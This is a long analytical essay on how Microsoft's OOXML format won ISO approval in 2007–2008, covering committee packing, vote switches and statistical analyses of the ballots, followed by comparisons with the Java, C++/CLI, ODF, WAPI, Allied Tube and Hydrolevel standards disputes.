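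A technical committee has good reason to keep to the technical content of a draft, as the Swiss ruling required, and Brown imposed a similar limit in Geneva. But the Swiss limit excluded more of the opponents' arguments than Microsoft's, because many of the objections to OOXML concerned licensing and the value of a second document standard.

One member could also block a decision where a committee needed near-unanimity. According to Michiel Leenaars, director of the Internet Society's Dutch chapter, the chair of the Dutch committee protested that Microsoft alone had stopped an almost unanimous "conditional approval". Under the JTC 1 rules, conditional approval called for a no vote, so the Dutch abstention that followed helped Microsoft.

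Germany's rules on late joiners worked against OOXML's opponents. Deutsche Telekom, which opposed the format, got no vote because it had tried to join the committee at the last minute, according to the news site heise. In Sweden, a company that arrived that late could have voted after paying the fee at the meeting.

### Letters, officials and ministers

On the day ISO announced the final result, FFII's *ISO captured by vendor Microsoft* (2008) accused Microsoft of using "political interventions of ministers" to win votes. The evidence for this accusation is much weaker than for those about Sweden or the US committee, because it consists of a campaign group's claim.

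There is better evidence of efforts to create an appearance of public support. Of the 207 public comments INCITS received, 171 were letters of general support for OOXML and 31 were letters of general opposition. One supporter began by acknowledging that the text was "a form letter from Microsoft". Mahugh agreed that many people had used a form letter, but added that committees around the world were also receiving many comments copied from a single source. In Spain, which abstained in the vote, the head of Andalusia's innovation department complained that Microsoft had wrongly told the national body that the region supported OOXML. The complaint deserves more weight than a rumour because it came from the official whose position was in dispute, but it is only one side's account.

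Opponents also turned to governments, usually after losing a vote. Besides the requests to the Norwegian and Portuguese ministries, the British MP John Pugh tabled a parliamentary question about BSI, which had switched its vote from no to yes in March 2008, according to The Register's *OOXML approved as international standard?*.

### Eleven new P-members

JTC 1 had 30 P-members when OOXML entered the fast track and 41 when the ballot closed. Computerworld's *Critics* names the eleven newcomers as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Lisa Rajchel, the JTC 1 secretary, confirmed that all eleven were entitled to vote. Edge, relying on Updegrove, says they upgraded in the last two weeks.

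Before the count, Updegrove said that if all the new members voted yes, the upgrades would be the most egregious case he had seen of one company playing the system. Nine of them voted yes, with Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon and Pakistan approving without comments and Malta, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela approving with comments. Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained.

None of this shows who, if anyone, persuaded the eleven countries to upgrade. Edge found the timing suspicious but thought Microsoft's role was a matter for speculation. Eight of the eleven failed to vote in a later SC 34 ballot, which suggests that most cared only about OOXML. However, several long-standing members also missed that ballot, including some that had opposed OOXML, and a country may reasonably take an interest in a single standard.

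The eleven did not act as a bloc either. Venezuela sent 73 comments with its yes vote in 2007 and appealed against the final result in 2008. If Microsoft did encourage Venezuela's upgrade, it did not secure the country's lasting support.

The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Finland compared the September votes with Transparency International's corruption index. It found, as EDRi reported, that more corrupt countries were more likely to approve OOXML without reservations. This correlation is poor evidence of bribery. Countries that score badly on the index also tend to be poorer, and a small standards body may send no comments because it has nobody to review 6,000 pages.

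### The campaign against OOXML

Microsoft complained that its competitors were using the same tactics they accused it of using. In its open letter of February 2007, it accused IBM of leading a global campaign to stop JTC 1 from even considering OOXML because ODF had gone through JTC 1 first. Matusow wrote that many of the Swedish companies were partners of both Microsoft and IBM, and that IBM had called them too, asking them to join and vote no. He added that Google had joined the Swedish group late and that Red Hat had joined V1 just to vote against OOXML.

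SIS spokeswoman Erika Messing supported part of this account, telling The Local that "both sides joined very late". Matusow is the only source for IBM's calls to Swedish partners, but IBM's effort in the United States is documented. V1's members submitted 300 comments, and 234 of them came from IBM.

After the first ballot, Google (2007) welcomed the result and wrote that it had "represented our position in many countries". It argued that reviewers had too little time, that OOXML depended on undocumented Microsoft features, and that a second format would raise costs for software makers. Google also had a commercial interest, because its online office programs used ODF.

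Sun supported ODF and voted against approving OOXML in V1. But its representative, Jon Bosak, told the committee that Sun wanted OOXML to become an ISO standard once changes had made it technically capable of meeting its goals.

Some opponents also considered packing committees. On an Internet Society mailing list, one member proposed that if 14 Microsoft partners joined the Belgian committee before the next vote, opponents should bring in at least 12 independent professionals. In *ooXML*, a Slovenian participant, borka (2007), replied that this would be difficult because the Slovenian committee had only 15 places. Microsoft's *Jason Matusow talks about the US vote* reports that activists also offered a 2,500-euro bounty as part of the campaign against OOXML.

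On the available figures, Microsoft's side brought in more new voters than the campaign against OOXML did. About 20 of the 23 late joiners in Sweden were Microsoft partners. In V1, 14 of the 19 newcomers voted for approval, so at most five joined to oppose it. Norway was the exception, where most of the newcomers opposed OOXML.

### Was it legitimate to recruit allies?

Robertson said after the Swedish vote that Microsoft had "openly encouraged its partners to participate where they have an interest". Matusow's fuller defence was that the rules allowed late joining, that the companies had real business interests in document formats, and that each was free to vote as it chose. SIS agreed that the rules allowed late joining. The point about business interests also has merit, since a committee of seven organisations hardly represented the American software industry, and a standards body that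 wants more companies to participate cannot easily object when a controversial text attracts them.

Updegrove partly accepted this argument. In the discussion under his article on V1, he said that the system's strength was that anyone could have a voice, but its weakness was that only those with the most at stake were likely to use it.

The defence is weakest on whether partners could vote freely. The Swedish email specified which way they should vote, and companies that depend on Microsoft for business could expect to please it by complying, even without an offer of support. Separately, companies that joined SIS at the last minute had missed six months of discussion. The same objection applies to Google, which also joined late.

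Recruiting partners who knew the format and joined in time to work on the comments was ordinary participation. Offering them a benefit for a yes vote went beyond that, and Microsoft itself treated the offer as a breach of its policy. Most documented cases fall between these two practices, and the rules at the time permitted them.

### Investigations and court cases

In January 2008 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Microsoft that covered the interoperability of OOXML. It acted on a complaint by the European Committee for Interoperable Systems, a coalition of Microsoft's competitors. In February the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission was also looking at Microsoft's conduct during the standardisation process. In March European standards bodies confirmed to the Financial Times that the Commission had written to ask how they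 had prepared their votes.

In May, Microsoft announced that future versions of Office would save files in ODF as well as its own formats. The Commission replied that it would need time to decide whether this affected its investigation, according to Out-Law News' *European Commission will mull Microsoft concession*. There is no public record of a Commission decision against Microsoft over the votes.

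The UK Unix and Open Systems User Group asked the High Court to review BSI's decision to change its vote to yes. In June 2008 the judge refused, finding no "arguable breach of the procedures of BSI" or of procedural fairness. The ruling dealt with whether BSI had acted properly, not with how companies had lobbied its members.

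## Did the campaign decide the outcome?

A sponsor could win the OOXML vote by bringing in friendly voters or by changing existing votes. New voters could help only until the first ballot closed on 2 September 2007. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Draft Agenda DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting 2008-02 in Geneva, Switzerland*, only the national bodies that had responded by then could vote again, with the membership status they held at the time. The change from defeat in September to approval in March therefore came from countries that had already voted.

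### The eleven new P-members

Electronic Frontier Finland (Effi), which opposed OOXML, compared the eleven countries that had recently become P-members with the thirty longer-standing members. The table leaves out abstentions.

| P-members, September 2007 | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Old | 8 | 14 | 36% |

Effi used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if new and old members did not really differ. Imagine writing the 17 yes votes and 15 no votes on cards and dealing ten cards at random to the new members. The probability that they get nine or ten yes cards is

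[C(17, 9) × C(15, 1) + C(17, 10)] / C(32, 10) ≈ 0.0060

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cards from n. Adding the equally improbable deals in which the new members get almost no yes cards gives Effi's figure, p = 0.0073, or about 7 in 1,000.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. As Effi acknowledged, the test cannot show the cause. The new P-members also look less unusual when compared with the national bodies that were not P-members, which favored OOXML by 34 votes to 3, or 92%. The new P-members had just come from that group and voted almost exactly like the countries that stayed in it. Anyone looking for extra P-members to vote yes could have picked nearly any country in the group.

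The new members raised approval among P-members from 36% to 53% by upgrading. Without them, OOXML would have needed seven old members to switch from no to yes, rather than five.

### Votes and perceived corruption

Effi compared the votes with the corruption index, on which a low score means more perceived corruption. It first split the 70 voting members of JTC 1 at the median score. The half with more perceived corruption approved OOXML by 23 votes to 7, and the other half by 13 to 11. A gap that large in that direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.073), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

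Effi then switched to a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the countries by score and checks whether the yes voters tend to rank lower than the no voters. This uses more information than splitting the countries into halves. The test gave p = 0.019 for all national bodies except Fiji, which had no score, and a weaker result for P-members alone (p = 0.085).

The rank-sum test suits the data, but Effi chose it after seeing the first result, which makes the lower figure less convincing. That figure also partly depends on 17 bodies outside JTC 1, which had a median score of only 3.0 and voted 15 to 0 in favour, with 2 abstentions. Neither test can separate corruption from other causes, such as poverty.

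The correlation was gone by March. Effi (2008) found that among countries scoring at least 6, only Canada and New Zealand still voted no, while Brazil, China, Ecuador, India, Iran and Venezuela, all below the median, also voted no. Most of the countries that changed the result had little perceived corruption, such as Denmark, Finland and Norway. Even if bribery or weak institutions helped OOXML in September, they do not explain why it passed in March.

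### Who changed sides

Effi's second analysis shows how the 41 P-members moved between the ballots.

| Vote in September 2007 | Yes in 2008 | No in 2008 | Abstained in 2008 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| No | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Abstained | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 9 | 41 |

The country list in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) makes it possible to identify the countries that changed their votes. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom went from no to yes. Finland, Slovenia, and Trinidad and Tobago went from abstention to yes. France went from no to abstention. Venezuela went from yes to no, and Kenya and Turkey went from yes to abstention. Of the ten countries that moved to yes, only Trinidad and Tobago was a late joiner.

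Across all 87 national bodies, yes votes rose from 51 to 61 and no votes fell from 18 to 10. The figures show Cuba, an O-member, switching from yes to no. But according to Updegrove's *OOXML has been adopted* (2008), Cuba maintained that it had also voted no the first time and that its vote had been recorded incorrectly. If Cuba is right, the September defeat was only slightly larger than the figures show.

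Finland gave the clearest reasons for changing its vote. ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML* reported that around 40 experts argued for five hours at SFS, the Finnish national body. SFS normally works by consensus, but the meeting did not fully reach one, so the chair decided. Juha Vartiainen, a technical adviser at SFS, said software companies had not changed their positions, but representatives of central and local government now thought the Geneva changes had improved the draft enough to approve it.

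In Britain, BSI explained its switch in an email reprinted in *British Standards Institute (BSI) Under Fire After Possible 'Inside Job'* (2008), a post on Techrights, a blog hostile to Microsoft. BSI wrote that it had asked its technical committee to review the British position after Geneva, and that the committee "made a consensus decision". The Unix users who later took BSI to court disputed the consensus. According to iTnews' *UK Unix users sue British Standards body over OOXML*, they said that one of the five votes at the committee's meeting on 17 March, reportedly IBM's, was against OOXML. They also complained that BSI had not let its policy committee, which had raised concerns about intellectual property in September, advise on the decision.

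Denmark's national body had reported that the Geneva meeting approved all of Denmark's comments. Its committee still could not agree on what advice to give about the vote, according to a participant's comment under a post by Microsoft's Brian Jones, *Denmark vote is now “yes” for Open XML* (2008). Norway also cited the revisions, although most of its committee rejected that reasoning. Contemporary reports list the switches by Ireland, Japan, Slovenia and South Korea without giving reasons, so the switches of nearly half of the established members that moved to yes remain unexplained.

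### How many votes did the result depend on?

OOXML comfortably passed the test for all national bodies, but the vote among P-members was closer. The table shows the final count altered in several ways, and OOXML still passes the test for all national bodies in every row.

| Change to the P-members' final votes | Yes–no | Yes share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24–8 | 75.0% | Passes |
| Two yes votes become no | 22–10 | 68.8% | Passes |
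| Three yes votes become no | 21–11 | 65.6% | Fails |
| Eight yes votes become abstentions | 16–8 | 66.7% | Passes |
| Nine yes votes become abstentions | 15–8 | 65.2% | Fails |
| The eleven late joiners do not count | 16–6 | 72.7% | Passes |
| The seven that moved from no to yes abstain | 17–8 | 68.0% | Passes |
| Norway and Denmark vote no and Finland abstains | 21–10 | 67.7% | Passes |

The late joiners did not decide the final count. Eight of them voted yes, Ecuador and Venezuela voted no, and Turkey abstained. Without these eleven members, approval would have fallen by only about two percentage points. The result changed because established members moved from 8–14 against to 16–6 in favor between the ballots.

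This arithmetic assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way. But without the new P-members, the first ballot would have been a much heavier defeat, at 36%. That might have discouraged countries from switching, or pushed Ecma into larger concessions.

The seventh row shows that OOXML would have passed even if all seven of its former opponents had abstained.

Norway's switch, the most openly disputed one, did not change the outcome by itself. Critics wanted ISO to count Norway as a no, but OOXML would still have passed with 23 of 32 votes, or 72%. The last row shows the result if all three countries whose committees demonstrably did not agree on a yes had kept their September votes. OOXML still passes, but one more switch from yes to no would have defeated it.

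The margin was small enough that the campaign could have decided the outcome by swaying established members. Opponents alleged that committees were packed in the United States and Switzerland, which voted yes both times. If those two and Norway had voted no, the text would have failed. But there is little evidence that the campaign decided all three votes. The American yes came from the executive board, not from the technical committee that the recruits had joined. For Switzerland, the evidence is little more than opponents' complaints. The recruiting is best documented in Sweden, but it gained Microsoft nothing there because SIS annulled the vote.

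### A better text, pressure or fatigue?

ISO attributed the new yes votes to changes in the text. Microsoft went further in a statement to BetaNews, calling the approval "proof that the consensus-building process worked". FFII blamed political intervention.

The fast-track rules support the first explanation. A no vote in September could mean that a country would approve the text if it were corrected, so it is not surprising that seven of the fifteen opponents switched after a round of corrections. Some countries also voted as one would expect if the text mattered to them. Denmark got the changes it wanted and voted yes, while Malaysia, which considered most of its technical concerns unresolved, continued to abstain.

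People disagreed about how much the text had improved. In an article on digi.no, the Norwegian Unix user group reviewed each of Norway's twelve comments. Norway had complained that more than a tenth of the examples were not valid XML, the markup language the format is built on, and the meeting accepted that correction. Norway had also wanted a shorter standard, but the only related change the group could find was the addition of 1,400 pages of collected syntax. Norway had asked for ISO date formats only, but the revision added them and kept the old ones, so programs would have to handle several date formats.

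The group opposed OOXML and judged the results strictly. It counted a request to split the standard into parts as ignored because the meeting had split it differently. A more lenient reader could have called that a partial success, which helps explain how Standard Norge could say the revisions had dealt with Norway's comments. Either way, Norway did not get the simpler format it had asked for.

The evidence that pressure changed particular votes is weaker than the evidence that companies applied it. BSI admitted receiving a great deal of correspondence, but maintained that its vote "was not permitted to be influenced by lobbying". In *BSI's Non-Answers To OOXML Questions*, a post to a free-software mailing list, Lynch (2008) asked what, if not lobbying, could explain the switch. In its email, BSI attributed the switch to the committee's review after Geneva, although an organisation that had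 given in to pressure would probably have offered the same explanation. No document or admission links a company's pressure to any of the ten votes that changed to yes. The closest evidence is a complaint from the Norwegian experts who resigned, which concerned letters they presumed Microsoft had influenced.

Fatigue is harder to test, but it better explains why six P-members kept abstaining than why seven opponents switched. A national body that did nothing in March kept its September vote, so a committee that was merely tired would have left its no in place. Some opponents may still have stopped caring enough to resist after a year of argument. Vartiainen said that the opposition in Finland was strong but "not so strong as last time".

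The improved text is the best-supported explanation for Finland's vote, and a plausible one for Denmark's and the United Kingdom's. The improvements were not fully separate from the campaign, because Microsoft and its partners had the staff to answer thousands of comments and negotiate with national bodies for months. This was a legitimate way to win votes, and probably more effective than recruiting new members. How much private lobbying added is unknown.

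### Empty seats in SC 34

SC 34 has its own P-members, and many countries joined it during the dispute. Their status there did not affect the OOXML vote, which depended on membership of JTC 1. But it did affect SC 34's other work, because a ballot failed if fewer than half of the P-members responded.

Updegrove (2007), in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34 “Grinds to a Halt”*, reported that no ballot had drawn enough responses since the OOXML vote closed. He had heard that about 90% of ballots used to. He blamed the newcomers, and quoted memos in which Ken Holman, who ran the subcommittee's secretariat, begged members to respond, even if only to abstain. Holman also asked countries that cared only about OOXML to go back to observer status.

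The official tallies support only part of this. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 872* (2007), 14 of 38 P-members responded to a ballot on RELAX NG, a language for describing the structure of XML documents. None of the eight late joiners with a vote in SC 34 responded, and Ecuador, Jamaica and Uruguay had no vote there. But 16 other members did not respond either, including seven that had opposed OOXML in September: Brazil, China, France, India, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa.

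Updegrove wrote that this ballot would have passed without the new P-members. If he meant only the eight late joiners, he was wrong, because turnout without them would still have been 14 of 30, less than half. Turnout rises to 13 of 23, more than half, if we also exclude the seven other countries that Holman's memos list as new P-members that summer. Those seven include New Zealand and South Africa, so both sides of the dispute had brought in members that neglected the rest of the work.

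Turnout had also been low before the last of the newcomers arrived. Only 8 of 32 P-members responded to a ballot that closed on 3 September, the day after the OOXML vote, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007). Without the seven late joiners on that list, the ballot would still have failed, with responses from 8 of 25. The newcomers made the turnout problem worse, which hurt people working on standards unrelated to OOXML.

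### Which OOXML did Office use?

SC 34 set up a working group to maintain the standard. In BetaNews' *ISO defends the positive outcome of the OXML vote*, ISO argued that any remaining problems were a reason to have such a body. Microsoft kept a strong presence in the group, with five of the 16 people at a June 2009 meeting. The work has continued for many years, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 29500-1 Document description and processing languages* (2025) is a draft of the standard's main part.

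Before the result, a Microsoft employee wrote in the company's *Ongoing support for IS 29500 (Open XML)* that Microsoft would update its products to follow the approved text if OOXML became an ISO standard. The value of that promise depended on whether the products would use the strict version of the format or the transitional one, which includes features for old documents. *At vælge OOXML er at vælge OOXML-Strict*, a paper by the Danish IT policy association IT-Politisk Forening, puts the main part of the standard, which describes Strict, at 5,560 pages and the transitional part at 1,464.

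Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML*, an article on a European Commission website, describes how Office had handled the versions of OOXML by 2014. Office 2007 wrote files in the original Ecma version. Office 2010 wrote Transitional, which remained the default in later releases. Office 2013 could also save files as Strict, but Office 2010 users needed a converter to open them, and Office 2010 saved them back as Transitional. Since all three versions shared file extensions such as .docx, users could not easily tell which one they had.

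Most of the experts in the article worked on LibreOffice or ODF, which compete with Microsoft's software and format, so their view that no product fully complied with Strict deserves some caution. They did give concrete examples. Italo Vignoli of the Document Foundation, which develops LibreOffice, saved a spreadsheet as Strict in Office 2013 and found wrong dates when reopening it. Björn Lundell, a computer scientist at the University of Skövde, reported that Microsoft's programs had trouble with files only four years old, though Lundell's study was unfinished.

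According to the ODF Alliance, even Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting and defended the process, declared in 2010 that "the entire OOXML project is now surely heading for failure". The alliance complained that Microsoft was extending Transitional instead of implementing Strict, so the improvements that had made OOXML acceptable to ISO had little effect. Government representatives in Finland had approved a better text in the votes of March 2008, but for several years Office did not write files in Strict, the cleaner version of it.

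ISO approval did not settle which formats governments would use. In April 2008, Norway's approved formats for publishing by public bodies were only HTML, PDF and ODF, and a minister still had to decide whether to add OOXML. The UK Cabinet Office backed ODF as its preferred format in early 2014. Spain's rules allowed ODF and the Strict version of OOXML. Juan Conde, who headed an open-source project in Andalusia's administration, knew of no office suite that fully complied with Strict and concluded that, under those rules, the administration should not be using OOXML.

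## What other cases show companies using standards procedures?

Companies had sought JTC 1 standards for their own technology before Microsoft did, and standards votes had attracted crowds of new members before OOXML. These older cases show which parts of the OOXML campaign were common and which were unusual.

### Sun's two attempts to standardise Java

Sun Microsystems, later a leading supporter of ODF, tried twice in the late 1990s to make Java an international standard. Java is a programming language with supporting software that lets the same program run on different kinds of computer. In March 1997 Sun became the first single company to apply to JTC 1 to be a PAS submitter.

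Sun lost the first ballot, with 8 P-members in favour, 14 against, 1 abstaining and 4 not voting, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Summary of Voting on Application from Sun Microsystems, Inc* (1997). Most of the opponents wanted a Java standard but objected to Sun's terms. Sun meant to keep control of later versions and of the Java trademark, so a company might have followed the standard exactly and still had no right to call its product Java. France complained that Sun "retains a final decision-making power" over the specifications. The Netherlands opposed giving the role to any single profit-making company.

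JTC 1 gave Sun two months to answer in writing and then let the members reconsider. During the second ballot, Sun and other large technology companies sent sales and marketing staff to lobby anyone who might affect the vote. In comments to the US national body, Microsoft argued that Sun had largely ignored the objections and had not shown that it could be a neutral steward of a standard. The US kept its no vote, and China also voted no, but Sun won by 20 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (1997) announced in November.

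At least eight of the fourteen opponents must have switched to yes, because only twelve of the yes votes could have come from other members. A swing of about that size had happened before, in 2008, when seven of the fifteen P-members that had opposed OOXML came to support it. Such a swing is not in itself a sign of misconduct, although both sponsors lobbied hard while answering objections.

The vote only gave Sun the right to submit a text. JTC 1 then changed its rules for the PAS route. According to the technology journalist William Fellows, the new rules would have required Sun to give up ultimate control over Java's development and maintenance. Sun abandoned the route in 1999. Alan Baratz, who ran Sun's Java business, partly blamed Microsoft, which he said had spent money to influence JTC 1. Microsoft called this a smokescreen and said that Sun had failed to persuade JTC 1 to rubber-stamp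 a proprietary process. Baratz's charge is only an allegation, and the new rules are enough to explain why Sun left.

Sun turned to Ecma, whose standards could go into the ISO/IEC fast track. France and Switzerland had suggested a similar route in their comments two years earlier. Fellows reported that Sun expected Ecma only to fix the wording of the specification, while Sun's own Java Community Process kept developing the technology. Success at ISO was also uncertain, since Microsoft had campaigned successfully there in 1996 against another Ecma text, a Sun-backed specification of the Windows programming interfaces. Sun later hired a former executive of the computer maker DEC who had helped defeat that specification.

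Ecma's members voted overwhelmingly in June 1999 to set up a technical committee for Java, TC41. But they dropped the guidelines that would have kept Sun in charge, which allowed Microsoft to propose its own changes, according to CNET News.com's *Java standard vote opens door for Microsoft*. Sun never handed over its specification. *Sun Open Standards Sham* (Davis, 1999) reproduces a message from the committee's chairman. According to the message, Sun claimed at the first meeting, in October, that it had unresolved intellectual property issues, and it then missed a 1 December deadline to clarify its position. The chairman proposed writing the standard without Sun, from books and other public documents.

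Sun withdrew Java from the standards process on 7 December. According to PC Week's *Sun withdraws Java from standards process*, Sun vice-president George Paolini said that Ecma wanted to control the process and the copyright. SRO's *Sun Will Not Standardize Java* reported that Ecma made another proposal in February, which Sun also rejected.

Egyedi (2001), in *Why Java Was – Not – Standardized Twice*, concludes that Sun first used standardisation to draw attention to Java and to build confidence that its specification would be open and stable. Sun then returned to proprietary control in response to standards politics and changes in the market. It lost its first ballot at JTC 1 but won the second by a wide margin, so a lack of votes did not stop it.

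Microsoft later let SC 34 maintain OOXML, a concession Sun had refused to make for Java. Microsoft probably had less to lose than Sun did. Sun sold Java on the promise that a program would run anywhere, and rival versions could have broken that promise. But Office could keep saving files in its own variant of OOXML however SC 34 changed the standard.

### Microsoft's C++/CLI

A year before OOXML reached the national bodies, Ecma sent them another Microsoft text, the specification for C++/CLI, a version of the programming language C++ adapted to Microsoft's .NET software. Ecma had set up a group in 2003 to standardise it, working from a Microsoft submission, and OSNews reported that the plan from the start was to use the fast track.

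The United Kingdom objected that ISO and IEC already had a C++ standard. Its paper, *Objection to Fast-track Ballot ECMA-372 in JTC1 N8037*, argues that C++/CLI was a new language and that a second standard with "C++" in its name would confuse the market. It asks Ecma to withdraw the text. OSNews quoted a passage in which the paper says it is not suggesting a "sinister plot" by Microsoft and describes the company as a strong contributor to the existing C++ committee.

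The ballot went ahead anyway, from 9 March to 9 August 2006, and the text failed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC22's *Table of Replies for ISO/IEC DIS 26926, C++/CLI Language Specification* (2006) instructed Ecma to decide whether to hold a meeting on the comments and revise the text for a second ballot. Griffiths (2006), in *Life in the Fast Lane*, saw no reason to doubt that Ecma would press ahead. No standard resulted, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *C++/CLI Language Specification* (2006) shows that the project was deleted in May 2008.

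OOXML had the same sponsor, the same submitting organisation and the same kind of five-month ballot, and it also failed the first time, so the fast track did not guarantee approval for a Microsoft text. The outcomes differed because Ecma and Microsoft spent months after the defeat winning over OOXML's opponents. A document format that governments might require was worth far more to Microsoft than a standard for one programming language, which may be why the company made that effort only once.

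### ODF and the wireless security contest

ODF also began as one company's format. OASIS based it on the file format that OpenOffice.org, Sun's open-source office program, had used since 2000. The OASIS committee first met in December 2002 and approved the standard in May 2005. A year later, ODF passed its PAS ballot with no votes against.

The fight over OOXML therefore had causes besides the short procedure. A committee that included several competing software makers had worked on ODF for more than two years, and ODF was about a seventh as long as OOXML. ODF also reached ISO first, so nobody could object that it duplicated an existing ISO document format.

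OASIS kept developing ODF and sent later versions to JTC 1, sometimes years after finishing them. Version 1.2, finished in 2011, passed unanimously in 2014. In the Java ballot, the United States had insisted that JTC 1 control all revisions where the submitter was "not a consensus-based standards body". Unlike Sun, a consortium could qualify as one. By working through OASIS, Sun got its format approved as an international standard while keeping development outside JTC 1, though it had to share control with OASIS's other members.

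Competing standards could also go through the fast track at the same time. In 2006 the national bodies voted on two ways of securing wireless networks. China's national body had submitted WAPI, which the Chinese government had earlier tried to make compulsory for equipment sold in China. The other was 802.11i, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American-based engineering association whose standards most wireless equipment already followed. Control of a huge market gave China a strong position at home, but it had only one vote in JTC 1. The national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed, accusing the IEEE of unfair lobbying, but the result stood.

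### The vote on plastic conduit

The clearest case of packing involves the National Electrical Code, an American safety code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organisation with about 31,500 members, revises the code every three years, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. Counsel for the steel company Allied Tube told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted it word for word and 19 with amendments.

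Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electric wires through walls and floors. Its product competed with steel conduit, and Allied was the largest American producer of steel conduit. In 1978 Carlon proposed adding plastic conduit to the code. An expert panel first rejected the proposal, then accepted it in December 1979. The proposal still had to pass a vote at the NFPA's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

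According to Judge Lumbard (1987) in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, Allied arranged for 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director, to join the NFPA and attend its meeting. It paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and expenses, or about $650 per person. Other steel companies did the same, bringing the total to 230 votes. Carlon already had four people scheduled to attend and signed up no more employees, though it sought support from the rest of the plastics industry and other NFPA members.

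Allied gave its recruits a seating plan and boxed lunches. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. A motion to send it back to the panel passed 394 to 390.

If all 230 steel votes went to the motion, it had 164 other supporters against 390 opponents. The recruits decided this vote, but nobody has shown that the late joiners decided the one on OOXML. The NFPA let no single interest hold more than a third of the seats on an expert panel, and the steel companies lost there. They won at the annual meeting, where the NFPA set no such limit. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote, and a simple majority of those present was enough.

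Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found that Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them and let the result stand. Carlon then sued. A jury found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which lets companies jointly petition the government even when they want to hurt a competitor. The judge thought that influencing a code that governments routinely adopt was equivalent to petitioning them.

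The appeals court disagreed and reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in June 1988 by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. According to the FTC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Neither Party* (2016), the Court held that the doctrine does not protect unethical or deceptive conduct "within the confines of a private standard-setting process", even if governments are likely to turn the standard into law. The ruling removed an immunity but did not make it illegal to bring allies to a vote. In their joint brief to the appeals court, the Department of Justice and FTC said that giving a standards body accurate information about the safety of a competitor's product would generally be lawful.

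Allied had a serious defence. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), its counsel, Marvin Frankel, stressed that there was scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous. The courts accepted that the concern had an objective basis, since burning conduit could give off toxic fumes in tall buildings. The jury found that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal within the NFPA. When the code finally admitted the product in 1984, it did so only for buildings of three storeys. Frankel compared the packing of the meeting to ordinary democratic politics, "not always elegant" but workable.

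The later limit on building height suggests that Allied's safety argument had merit, but that doesn't mean 155 people who took no part in the argument helped the NFPA assess it. A company can be right about a hazard and still damage the process for assessing it. In disputes over safety standards, commercial objections are hard to distinguish from safety concerns because nearly every commercial objection can be stated as one.

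### Misusing a committee post

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company's executive influenced the interpretation of a safety code rather than packing a meeting. The society, ASME, published a boiler safety code that most American states had written into law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for ASME to answer an inquiry in a way that suggested Hydrolevel's device did not comply. The competitor's sales staff used the answer against Hydrolevel.

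As the Department of Justice and FTC explained in their brief, the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law because its members had acted with its apparent authority. The members' scheme cost less than Allied's and was much harder to detect. It took a couple of well-placed people and a letter, and ASME's other members had no vote in which to oppose it.

### Who becomes a chair?

Hydrolevel shows how one company used a committee post, but not how companies usually obtain such posts. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) examines whether people become working group chairs because of who they are or who employs them. A chair coordinates the work, decides whether to accept technical contributions, and judges whether the group has reached consensus or needs to vote.

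Baron and Kanevskaia compared two organisations. In 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks, people take part as representatives of member companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, is open to any individual. The data cover 43,209 people, with 310,685 records of meeting attendance and 19,022 observations of someone chairing a working group. Baron and Kanevskaia tested whether a person's past attendance, technical contributions and patents, or the size and activity of their employer, predicted appointment as a chair. They also tested whether becoming a chair made a person more likely to be hired by one of the leading companies.

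Experience and expertise mattered most in both organisations. Working for a leading company also improved a person's chances, but this effect was statistically significant only at the IETF, where participants are supposed to speak for themselves. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that balanced representation of openly declared interests may protect selection on merit better than letting anyone take part as an individual. The comparison covers only two organisations, so other differences between them could explain the result.

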